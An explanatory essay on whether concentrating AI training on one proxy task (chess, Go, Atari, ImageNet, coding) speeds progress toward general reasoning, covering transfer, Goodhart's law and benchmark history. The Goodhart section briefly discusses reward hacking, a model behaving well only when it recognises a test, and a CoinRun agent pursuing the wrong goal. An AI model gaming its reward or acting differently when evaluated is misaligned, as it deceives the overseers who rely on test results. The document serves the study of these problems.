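# Single-proxy training targets and progress toward general reasoning

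## What a single training target is and what it is meant to speed up

Since the 1950s, artificial intelligence researchers have repeatedly concentrated on one measurable task, hoping that progress on it would lead to machines that reason well in general. Chess was an early choice, and image recognition, next-word prediction, competition mathematics and computer programming came later. General reasoning here means solving and planning through unfamiliar problems in many domains, without training on each. Nobody can measure that ability directly, so researchers rely on a proxy, a measurable task or score that stands in for it. A proxy becomes a training target when developers train a model to do better on it or use it to choose their methods. Many proxies are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

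People who favour a single target expect general reasoning to arrive sooner if staff, data and computing power go to one well-chosen task than if the same resources are spread across many. Reflection's *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025), a strategy statement from an AI company, makes this claim directly. It proposes building a superintelligent coding system first, then using the same blueprint for every other kind of work on a computer. It argues that a fully autonomous programmer needs advanced reasoning and a way of improving its own work, and that other computer work needs the same things. Reflection cites its team's record with language models and game-playing systems such as AlphaGo as grounds for confidence. That record is good evidence that the team can build strong systems, but weak evidence that skill at code carries over to other work, or that a team with the same budget and a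 broader programme would have been slower.

The choice can be written down. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026), a paper on training one model in several domains at once, gives each domain a weight α, with the weights adding up to 1, and has the model maximise the weighted sum of its expected rewards R:

α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + … + α_D R_D

A single target puts all the weight on one domain. The claim behind this strategy is that it produces general reasoning faster than spreading the weight more evenly. One reason it might is that updates from different domains can interfere with each other in a shared model. But they can also reinforce each other, which is the argument for training on a mix of domains.

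A single training target can cover one subject or many. A chess program is trained toward one score on one subject. A language model that learns to predict the next word is also trained toward one score, but over text on nearly every subject people write about. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, drew a related contrast in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. In the first stage of training, developers take all the text they can get, so they don't have to choose. For the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, they have to decide which tasks to build. Concentrating on one subject clearly means leaving others out only at this later stage.

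### Method transfer and skill transfer

Supporters of the strategy may be hoping for either of two things. One is method transfer, where a technique developed for one task works on others once somebody trains a new system with it. A whole research field can organise around a score in this hope. The Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, was first shown to work on a single translation dataset. As the AI researcher Shunyu Yao recounts in *The Second Half* (2025), it went on to drive progress in computer vision, language processing and reinforcement learning. Other people made that progress by training new systems with the design, and the original translation system gained none of those abilities.

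With skill transfer, training a model on one task makes that same model better at others. This is much more to hope for than method transfer, since a chess program may be useless at everything else and still produce search techniques that other programs can use. Reflection's plan seems to rely on both. Reusing a blueprint is method transfer, while the prediction that coding capabilities will "seamlessly transfer" to other computer tasks sounds like skill transfer.

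When a field gathers around one score, methods that do badly on that score may never get a fair trial. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a literature review, reports such an argument by Koch and Peterson about the deep learning boom. Around 2014, several other approaches to machine learning, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, faded quickly, which Koch and Peterson attribute partly to benchmarks that suited deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with scale. If researchers can publish well only by beating the best existing accuracy, small improvements to proven methods become the safest thing to work on. It is hard to tell how much the field lost this way, since the abandoned methods may have been worse.

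The worry about skill transfer is overtraining. Sutskever illustrated it with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every proof technique and algorithm, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said current models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. Patel saw two possible responses: add many more kinds of training task, or find a way of learning that gets more general benefit from one. Adding tasks would mean giving up the single target. One weakness of the analogy is that Sutskever also gives the second student an unexplained "it" factor, so the students differ in more than how much they practised.

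### Three kinds of training

Most of the recent evidence concerns language models, which developers train in stages. Take a toy problem: a train leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes, so when does it arrive? (The answer is 16:15.)

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers feed it enormous amounts of writing and adjust it to assign a higher probability to the word that comes next. Given the train problem, it may write the answer, or it may write another train problem, because on a worksheet one exercise often follows another.

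In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on example answers. They show it the train problem with a worked solution (95 minutes is 1 hour 35, and so on) and adjust it to imitate the solution word by word.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only the final answer. The model writes its own attempts, and a program compares each result with 16:15, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. In the simplest version, as Sutskever explained to Patel, the score for the finished solution is the training signal for every step that led to it. So a model that mistakenly converts 1 hour 45 minutes to 95 minutes, then adds ten minutes too many, also arrives at 16:15 and gets the full reward.

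Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran all of this on one small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model solved 71.6% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. A copy given supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 worked solutions solved 65.8%, and a copy trained by reinforcement learning on 5,000 mathematics problems solved 79.8%. On the much harder AIME competition problems, however, fine-tuning raised the score from 7.7% to 14.8%, slightly above the 14.3% from reinforcement learning, so it would be rash to conclude from the MATH500 drop that imitation does harm.

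### What would count as evidence

To show that skills transfer, researchers need scores on tasks the model did not train on. In Yin and colleagues' mathematics run, the training problems contained almost no programming, yet the share of short programming tasks the model solved on the HumanEval benchmark rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, stayed at 43.4%. The training therefore carried over to programming but apparently not to science. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) describes such unevenness as a general pattern, in which the amount of transfer depends strongly on the training domain.

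Even the programming gain is hard to credit to mathematics. In another run, Yin and colleagues trained on ordinary chat requests and replaced the answer check with a reward model (a second network that scores answers by imitating human preferences). This run raised the HumanEval score by 23.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the mathematics run. Much of the improvement may therefore come from almost any kind of reinforcement learning. It may also be elicitation, in which training gets a model to use abilities it already had.

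Testing the claim about speed also requires comparing the single target with a mixture of tasks at equal compute. Otherwise, a broad programme can look better only because it used more compute. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained on questions from many fields, scores 50.0% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 43.4% for Yin and colleagues' mathematics run. But its developers used 230,000 prompts and about 1,500 hours of processor time, whereas Yin and colleagues used 5,000 prompts and some 21 to 27 hours per run (eight processors for about three hours). When they trained on 5,000 questions from General-Reasoner's own multi-domain collection, the model scored 38.9% on GPQA-Diamond, lower than with mathematics alone.

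| Training from the same base model | Prompts | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 |
| Mathematics only | 5,000 | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 |
| Many domains | 5,000 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 |
| General-Reasoner-4B, many domains | 230,000 | 77.0 | 85.4 | 50.0 |

At equal size, neither training set is clearly better. The 4.5-point difference on GPQA-Diamond is about nine of its 198 questions, and each setting was run only once, so the result doesn't settle much. But the comparison does show that the 50.0 score can't be taken as proof that variety works better for a given effort.

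Researchers also have to choose which untrained tasks to test. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality as a model's expected performance across a whole distribution of tasks, rather than on a fixed subset. The paper illustrates this with a thought experiment in which an engineer who designs a robot for handball and badminton finds that it fails at polo, while one who optimises for all three sports succeeds. The thought experiment stipulates these outcomes, so it would take a real experiment to find out whether practice at two sports helps with a third. Someone must also decide which tasks belong in the distribution, and a narrow enough choice would make any specialist look general.

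*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lays out three steps from a benchmark score to a claim about an ability. The score must first hold for new questions of the same kind, which requires that the test questions stayed out of training. It must then hold on other benchmarks for the same ability. Finally, the benchmarks must capture what people mean by the ability. Each step needs its own evidence, and a claim about general reasoning needs all three.

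Evidence for method transfer is different because it has to test a technique. Researchers can retrain the same designs from scratch on unfamiliar data and see whether the better ones stay better. Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes such a test for image recognition, in which the leading designs kept their order on a dataset built to be as unlike the original benchmark as possible. This is good evidence that the benchmark identified designs that are useful more widely, at least within image recognition. It doesn't show whether working on several benchmarks at once would have led researchers to those designs earlier or later.

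The historical case for single targets has the same gap. Scores on chosen tasks have risen, often sharply, and AI systems have become more capable in general. But computing power and data grew over the same years, and nobody can rerun the period with effort spread more evenly. Hardt thinks benchmarks did drive progress, but calls this more a "hindsight observation" than a scientific lesson. People also tend to remember the targets that led to progress. And scores can rise for reasons unrelated to general ability. Sutskever suspects that developers, wanting good results on release day, take inspiration from published tests when they decide what to train on. To the extent that they do, those tests stop measuring performance on unfamiliar tasks.

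### Goodhart's law and four ways a proxy fails

That last problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. A common modern wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), several of which can operate at once.

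Regressional failure is the mildest, and no imperfect measure escapes it. Suppose a developer tests many versions of a model on a benchmark and keeps one with a very high score. Some of that score reflects ability and some reflects luck, for instance in which questions the test happened to contain. Write

score = ability + error

and let ability and error be independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The developer selects a system that scored 3. Since both parts have the same distribution, neither is more likely than the other to account for the high total, and on average each supplies half of it. The expected ability is 1.5.

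Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for means of zero reduces to

expected ability = score × Var(ability) / (Var(ability) + Var(error))

With the numbers above, this is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. On a noisier test, with an error variance of 3, a score of 3 would indicate an ability of only 0.75. The shortfall also grows as selection gets harsher. In the original case, a score of 6 indicates an ability of 3. Higher scores still indicate higher ability, so the top scorer remains the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows the two variances can use Bayes' rule to discount the score.

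This reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. When very large errors are common enough (when they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), score and goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. A cruder example gives some of the intuition. If a grading bug adds 100 points to one system in a thousand, practically every system above 50 scored that high because of the bug, and their average ability is about zero.

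Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes a system outside the range where anyone observed the link between proxy and goal. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a reward model learns from data in which longer answers are always better, so it keeps scoring longer answers higher even past the point where extra length adds nothing. They had seen models produce very long answers when a short one would have been better. They also suspected that extremal failure was the main reason quality in their own measurements first rose and then fell as the proxy score climbed.

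Length can also lead to causal failure. Length and quality may be correlated only because informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Training a model to write longer answers then raises the score without adding information. This can happen even at ordinary lengths, because the failure comes from intervening on the proxy. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data, is a similar case because it raises the score without requiring better reasoning, much like the teacher who changes the grades in Manheim and Garrabrant's example.

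Adversarial failure requires another agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. In AI, the agent may be human. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, and Patel suggested that the real reward hackers are researchers who focus too much on the tests. Sutskever thought they mostly do it inadvertently, which makes it a borderline case of adversarial failure.

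The adversarial agent may also be the model itself. Gao and colleagues judged in 2022 that the models in their experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. OpenAI has since reported that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of behavioural tests. A model would be clearly adversarial if it behaved well only when it recognised a test, in order to protect some other aim. Awareness alone is not enough, because a model can respond differently to a test without having any aim that conflicts with the tester's.

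## Games as the single target, 1950 to 2019

Early AI researchers hoped for more from chess than from almost any other task. In 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the first article on programming a computer to play it. The historian Nathan Ensmenger recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011) that Shannon liked chess because its rules and goal are sharply defined and because people generally thought it required thinking. If a machine played well, people would therefore have to either admit that machines can think or narrow their idea of thinking.

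In 1958, Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor", on the condition that the machine found its moves in something like the way people do. Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took almost forty.

The Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod made a more modest case when he called chess the Drosophila, or fruit fly, of artificial intelligence. John McCarthy (1989), who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", recalled in *The Fruitfly on the Fly* that Kronrod may have said this to physicists who complained that his chess match was using up their computer time, probably in 1966 (McCarthy elsewhere gave the year as 1965). McCarthy explained the comparison with an imaginary critic who asks a geneticist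 why he doesn't work on elephants, which are far more useful than fruit flies. The geneticist answers that fruit flies breed in two weeks, cost little to feed and fit into a bottle by the thousand. The comparison implies only that methods developed on chess would transfer to other problems. Newell, Shaw and Simon expected more, because they thought a good chess machine would already contain much of what general intelligence needs.

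### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

A chess program can't follow every game to its end, so it looks a fixed number of half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player) and scores each position it reaches, mostly by counting pieces. It then works backwards, assuming that White will always choose the move with the highest score and Black the move with the lowest. This procedure is called minimax.

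The computation required rises steeply with search depth. With W moves per position and a depth of D half-moves, the program has to score W^D positions. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, puts the average number of moves in a chess position at about 35, so searching six half-moves deep means scoring 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, positions.

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same best move with less work. Suppose White has two moves to compare, and the program has established that the first is worth 5 against Black's best reply. It then finds that one of Black's replies to the second move leads to a score of 3. Black may have an even better reply, but White already has a move worth more than 3, so the program can drop the second move without looking at Black's other replies.

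The saving is largest when the program happens to examine the best moves first. If it always did so, then for an even number of half-moves it would need to score only

2 × W^(D/2) − 1

positions. For six half-moves this is 2 × 35³ − 1 = 85,749, about 21,000 times fewer than before. No program orders its moves perfectly (one that could would hardly need to search), but good ones came fairly close. Even in the ideal case, looking two half-moves further multiplies the work by 35. That is expensive, but it also meant that a faster computer would play better chess without anybody having a new idea.

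### Deep Blue and the racing fruit flies

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. It ran alpha-beta search on 480 custom chess chips and examined about 200 million positions per second. The match showed that enough search, guided by a scoring function that experts had tuned by hand, could beat the best human player. It showed very little about general reasoning, because Deep Blue could only play chess.

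Many observers took Shannon's second option and narrowed their idea of thinking. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had already remarked in 1996 that "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess". Among the variants of Goodhart's law, extremal failure comes closest to describing this case. Chess skill may correlate with general ability in people, who have to use general faculties to play, but nobody had observed whether the correlation held for a machine that searched millions of positions.

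In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) blamed tournaments for the way computer chess had developed. He wrote that if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding racing fruit flies, there would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies", and that computer chess had developed in a similar way.

McCarthy supported the joke's point with a list of mechanisms that people use in chess and that programs would need for harder problems. People consider only promising moves. Early programs did too, but around 1969 leading programmers switched to examining every move. People also apply a judgement about one position to similar ones. An early Soviet program did this, but tournament programs rejected the same bad move millions of times. Finally, people divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and think about each somewhat separately. McCarthy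 asked readers to imagine chess on a board of 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play almost as well as on a normal board, while existing programs would be unable to search deeply.

Ensmenger's history explains why brute-force, or full-width, search won out in computer chess. Shannon had expected it to be slow and weak, and preferred programs that select a few promising lines. But full-width search was easy to program and hard to break, and it improved with each new generation of computers. Tournaments and numerical ratings made the improvement visible, which mattered to a field that had trouble showing progress elsewhere. After Chess 4.0, a full-width program, won championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned the selective approach. Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced little fundamental theory and distracted researchers from more general work.

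He makes a good case that the field narrowed. But McCarthy himself conceded that examining every move made programs play better, since early programs sometimes discarded good moves. So the tournaments did pick out the stronger method for chess, and whether selective programs would have taught researchers more is a guess about work that mostly never happened. Some of the damage may also have come from secrecy. In 1989 McCarthy had divided chess programmers into sportsmen and businessmen, neither of whom had much reason to publish how their programs worked. (Deep Blue's designers did publish a technical description, in 2002.)

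The defence of computer chess rests mainly on its search methods. As Marsland noted, chess gives an exact way to compare algorithms, because the better one finds the right value while visiting fewer positions. Techniques that chess programmers refined, such as storing the results for positions already searched, became standard in other search problems. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) mentions uses of planning algorithms in logistics and chemical synthesis. These examples support research on games in general better than they support the focus on chess. In 1986 Marsland still described chess programs as the major application of alpha-beta, and the chemistry work used Monte Carlo tree search, which came out of computer Go.

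Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, defended brute force in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that methods that keep improving with more computing power, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. If he is right, the field did learn something general from chess, though not what Newell, Shaw and Simon had hoped.

### Learning systems, from Atari to MuZero

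In the 2010s the London company DeepMind built programs that learned to play games. Its Atari agent, DQN, received only the screen image and the score, and learned by trial and error to estimate how many points each joystick action would eventually bring. In 2015 DeepMind reported results on 49 games, using the same network design and settings for all of them but training a new network for each. The agent reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of the games.

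Developers judged a method by its results on dozens of Atari games, which discouraged tricks that work in only one. But they trained a separate agent for each game, so each agent still had a single target.

Go was harder for computers than chess. A position can have up to 361 possible moves, and nobody had found a good way to write a scoring function by hand. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone. Later that year, AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

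Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain how AlphaZero improves. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move (p) and an estimate of the final result (v), which runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search then explores the moves that the network favours, returning most often to those that turn out well. The share of its effort that goes to each move (π) is usually a better guide than the network's first guess, so training pushes p towards π. It also pushes v towards the actual result z. Apart from a small penalty on large network weights, training minimises

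(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where the sum runs over the possible moves. If the network's estimate was 0.2 in a game it went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If it gave a knight move a probability of 10% and the search spent 60% of its effort there, the second term pulls the 10% upwards. The improved network then guides the next search, which gives the network something better to imitate.

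Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours and the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games and another 64 to train the network, so even these short training times involved a large amount of computation. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

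This partly answers McCarthy's complaint. Selective search, which tournament competition had driven out of chess, returned through work on Go and won. McCarthy had also written that a Go program would have to divide the board into parts. He seems to have been wrong, at least in that DeepMind never had to program such a division. Kasparov, writing after AlphaZero's results, thought chess still had a role as "a laboratory of cognition".

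*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. The algorithm was general, but each trained network played only one game. Silver and colleagues used the same network architecture and almost all the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but trained "a separate instance" for each. The chess network's outputs stood for chess moves, so it could not represent a move in Go.

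MuZero, in 2019, no longer needed to be given the rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it one network that turns the board or screen into an internal state, a second that predicts the next internal state and the immediate reward for any action, and a third that predicts good moves and the eventual outcome. The internal state only has to make these predictions accurate, so it doesn't have to resemble the real board. The program plans by searching through sequences of predicted states. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041%, where 100% is the level of a human tester.

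That result took 20 billion frames of experience per game, or more than ten years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second. A version trained on 200 million frames (39 days) had a median score of 731%. Planning mattered less in Atari than in Go. Its benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per decision, and the agent played well even with one.

The method has since been applied beyond games. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites work by Mandhane and colleagues that applied MuZero to video compression. The progression from Go to chess, then Atari, then video is one of the clearest examples of method transfer in AI. In each of these tasks, though, a computer can calculate the score quickly and the agent can try again any number of times, so the example is less informative about tasks with neither feature.

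### How many levels an agent needs

Most Atari agents were tested on the same game they had trained on, often in nearly identical situations. An agent could therefore score highly either by learning to play or by memorising a sequence of actions that happened to work. Researchers at OpenAI found a way to tell the two apart, using games in which a program generates new levels.

The first was CoinRun, in which a character starts on the left and has to reach a coin on the far right without hitting an obstacle. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth on a new level in every episode, about two million levels in total. They then tested all nine on levels that none of them had seen, and the ninth agent did best. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially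 worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000.

Every agent trained for 256 million steps, which gives an equal-effort comparison that the history of single targets lacks. An agent with 100 levels spent an average of 2.56 million steps on each, while the ninth agent spent about 128 steps. Spreading the training over more levels clearly made agents better at handling new ones, although these were still levels of the same game. Cobbe and colleagues also narrowed the gap while keeping to 500 training levels, by using standard techniques against memorisation, and got a larger improvement by making the agent's actions more random.

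*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to 16 games, known together as Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their training and test scores. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also raised agents' scores on the training levels, even though they had practised each one less. The researchers think a varied set of levels works as a kind of curriculum, in which learning some levels helps with others.

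In one experiment, researchers trained agents on game levels in a fixed order, which is roughly how Atari training works. The agents became competent on the first several levels, and their training score rose steadily. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game as a whole.

Larger networks did better on unseen levels, but *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that standard algorithms still do significantly worse on them in all 16 games. These agents learned from scratch, so the results may not apply to language models trained on games, which start with much broader knowledge.

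### "Reward is enough"

One response to such results is that the games were too simple, and that a single target would work in a richer world. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, made this argument with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton in *Reward is enough* (2021). They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Researchers would then not need separate objectives for abilities such as perception, language and social skill, because an agent would acquire them wherever they helped it earn more reward.

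"Reward is enough" describes an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects. The agent has to recognise and handle pebbles to do this well, and to do it extremely well it might also have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help or run a company. AlphaZero offers some support for this idea on a small scale. Its only reward was the result of the game, yet it discovered the most common human chess openings on its own.

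The argument depends heavily on the environment. Chess contains no tides or people, so no amount of reward for winning at chess will teach an agent about them. But if the environment has to contain language, tools and other agents, the agent pursues one score across a huge variety of situations, as the ninth CoinRun agent did on a much smaller scale. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with the finding that variety helps, and gives little support to training on one narrow subject.

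It also doesn't settle whether this route is quick. Silver and his co-authors don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and MuZero's ten years of play per Atari game suggest that the amount could be very large. A reward might be enough in principle, but a mixture of more specific objectives might work faster.

Other critics object to reducing all of an agent's objectives to one number. Vamplew and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that intelligent agents often have to balance conflicting objectives, and that a list of separate rewards represents these better than a single score. A single score fixes the balance in advance, which they consider especially risky for a powerful system because a designer who gets the balance wrong may cause unsafe behaviour. A defender of scalar reward could answer that any agent has to choose in the end, and that every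 choice implies some weighting. This is reasonable, but it doesn't tell the designer which weights to use.

Abel and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks cannot be specified with a standard kind of reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and should turn left in one and right in the other, but it doesn't matter which. Left-then-right and right-then-left can both earn the maximum only if the two turns are equally good in each room, but then turning left twice also earns the maximum. A reward that also depends on the agent's earlier turn can specify this task, so the proof shows a limit of one common form of reward and does not refute the broader hypothesis.

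An agent can also earn the reward in training without learning the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on the usual CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the end, and then moved the coin elsewhere. The agent could still avoid obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, going to the coin and going to the end of the level had earned the same reward.

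## Shared tests in speech and image recognition, 1987 to 2017

Chess programmers could measure their progress with tournaments and ratings, but most other AI researchers before the late 1980s had no agreed way to measure theirs. Neither did their main funder, the US defence research agency DARPA, which gave large grants to a few leading laboratories with few conditions. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes a DARPA-commissioned history in which programme managers judge projects by the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at grantees' talks.

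By the mid-1980s researchers had promised more than they could deliver, and funders were losing patience. Speech recognition was in an especially weak position. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal for funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. It had received little money since then, apart from one attempt in the early 1970s.

### The common task framework

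In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed turning speech research into a competition. His colleague Charles Wayne organised the first competition in 1987. In what became known as the common task framework, the funder chooses one task, such as transcribing recorded speech, and supplies shared data. The organiser then tests each team's system on recordings that no team has heard, and a program counts the words it got right. The highest-scoring team wins the grant, but all teams have to share their methods. Modern benchmarks work in much the same way, although Freiesleben and Zezulka describe them as ending in a public leaderboard instead of a grant.

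Only two systems competed in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a program that followed hand-written rules, and BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states (roughly, the sounds the speaker intended). The model estimates from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given signal, then outputs the most probable words. BBN won narrowly. Five more teams joined the following year, and the hidden Markov model won easily.

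Such models had existed since the 1960s, but linguists who preferred theory had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". The score was crude because it didn't account for how much each word mattered to the sentence. But in two years it settled a dispute that researchers had failed to settle by argument.

In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021) quote the speech researcher Kenneth Church, who thought the programme got funded because it was "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and stayed funded because sponsors could measure its progress. Church also noticed that researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

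The data could be narrow, though. TIMIT, an early speech dataset, contains about five hours of recordings, with ten sentences from each of 630 speakers. Most speakers worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men and 92% were white. Barocas and colleagues consider it unsurprising that early speech recognition systems had significant demographic and racial biases.

DARPA also had a more limited aim than the early chess researchers. It wanted usable speech recognition and didn't expect this to produce general reasoning. As the framework spread to document search, translation and image recognition, each community worked on its own tasks, but all of them judged systems by the accuracy of their predictions on unseen data.

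### ImageNet

ImageNet, which became the most influential of these shared tests, is a collection of photographs labelled with nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. Its creators looked up each noun on search engines and the photo site Flickr. They then paid about 49,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check whether each photograph matched its noun.

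An annual competition from 2010 to 2017 used 1,000 of the categories. Of these, 118 were dog breeds and only three were kinds of people (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). Barocas and colleagues link the number of dog breeds to researchers' interest at the time in telling apart many similar classes.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the ImageNet contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below that of any competitor. Koch and Peterson stress how little of its design was new. It closely resembled a network that Yann LeCun had built in 1989, but LeCun's had three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. Its builders could train a network this large because they ran it on graphics cards, which were developed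 for video games and do many simple calculations at once. They also had about 1.3 million labelled images to train it on.

Research on neural networks grew rapidly the next year. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of how the field changed, notes that Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio later named AlexNet as the catalyst of the deep learning revolution.

### How far the gains carried

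ImageNet scores might have improved without models getting better at classifying other images. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, following the original procedures as closely as they could, then tested many published models on them.

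Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10. Barocas and colleagues equate the loss to about five years of progress. But models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. The relationship was close to a straight line, with each gain on the old test matched by a slightly larger gain on the new one. If researchers had only been fitting their models to the old test, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because their developers had had the most time to do so. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. Their result is good evidence that the progress was real, but it also shows that a figure such as "95% accurate" may not hold beyond the test used to measure it.

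*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2019) tested whether ImageNet gains carry over to other tasks, which new photographs of the same 1,000 things can't show. It compared 16 networks with different ImageNet scores on 12 other image datasets. One method froze the trained network and trained only a simple classifier on its output, while the other continued training the whole network on the new task. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and performance on the other datasets was 0.99 with frozen networks and 0.96 with further training, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

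These correlations are very high, but the study also found two weaknesses. Some common training techniques slightly raised a network's ImageNet score but made the network much worse at other tasks when its weights were frozen, a small case of Goodhart's law. On two small datasets whose categories closely resembled one another, pretraining on ImageNet hardly improved on training from scratch. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that the network designs generalised well, but that the features the networks learned were less general than people had thought.

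Most of those 12 datasets were academic benchmarks. In *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested models on six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as identifying animals in camera-trap photographs or classifying satellite images. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57% to 83%. On several of the datasets, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. For some tasks, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) helped even when a better network design did not.

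This may seem to conflict with the retraining test by Moritz Hardt's group, in which the leading designs kept their order on a very different dataset, ImageNot. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the group matched only ImageNet's size and number of classes, and picked images from a noisy web crawl by their captions alone. Each design also improved on earlier ones by a similar relative amount on both datasets.

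However, ImageNot is a huge collection of web pictures, and the experiment tested designs rather than trained models, so its results may not apply to a company with a few thousand medical scans. The gains from ImageNet were broad for web photographs but inconsistent for specialised images, where a developer would have had to check each case.

### Why a public test set held up

Machine learning researchers put their test sets online and reused them, running tens of thousands of evaluations on the popular ones, although statistics textbooks advise withholding test data until the end and using it only once.

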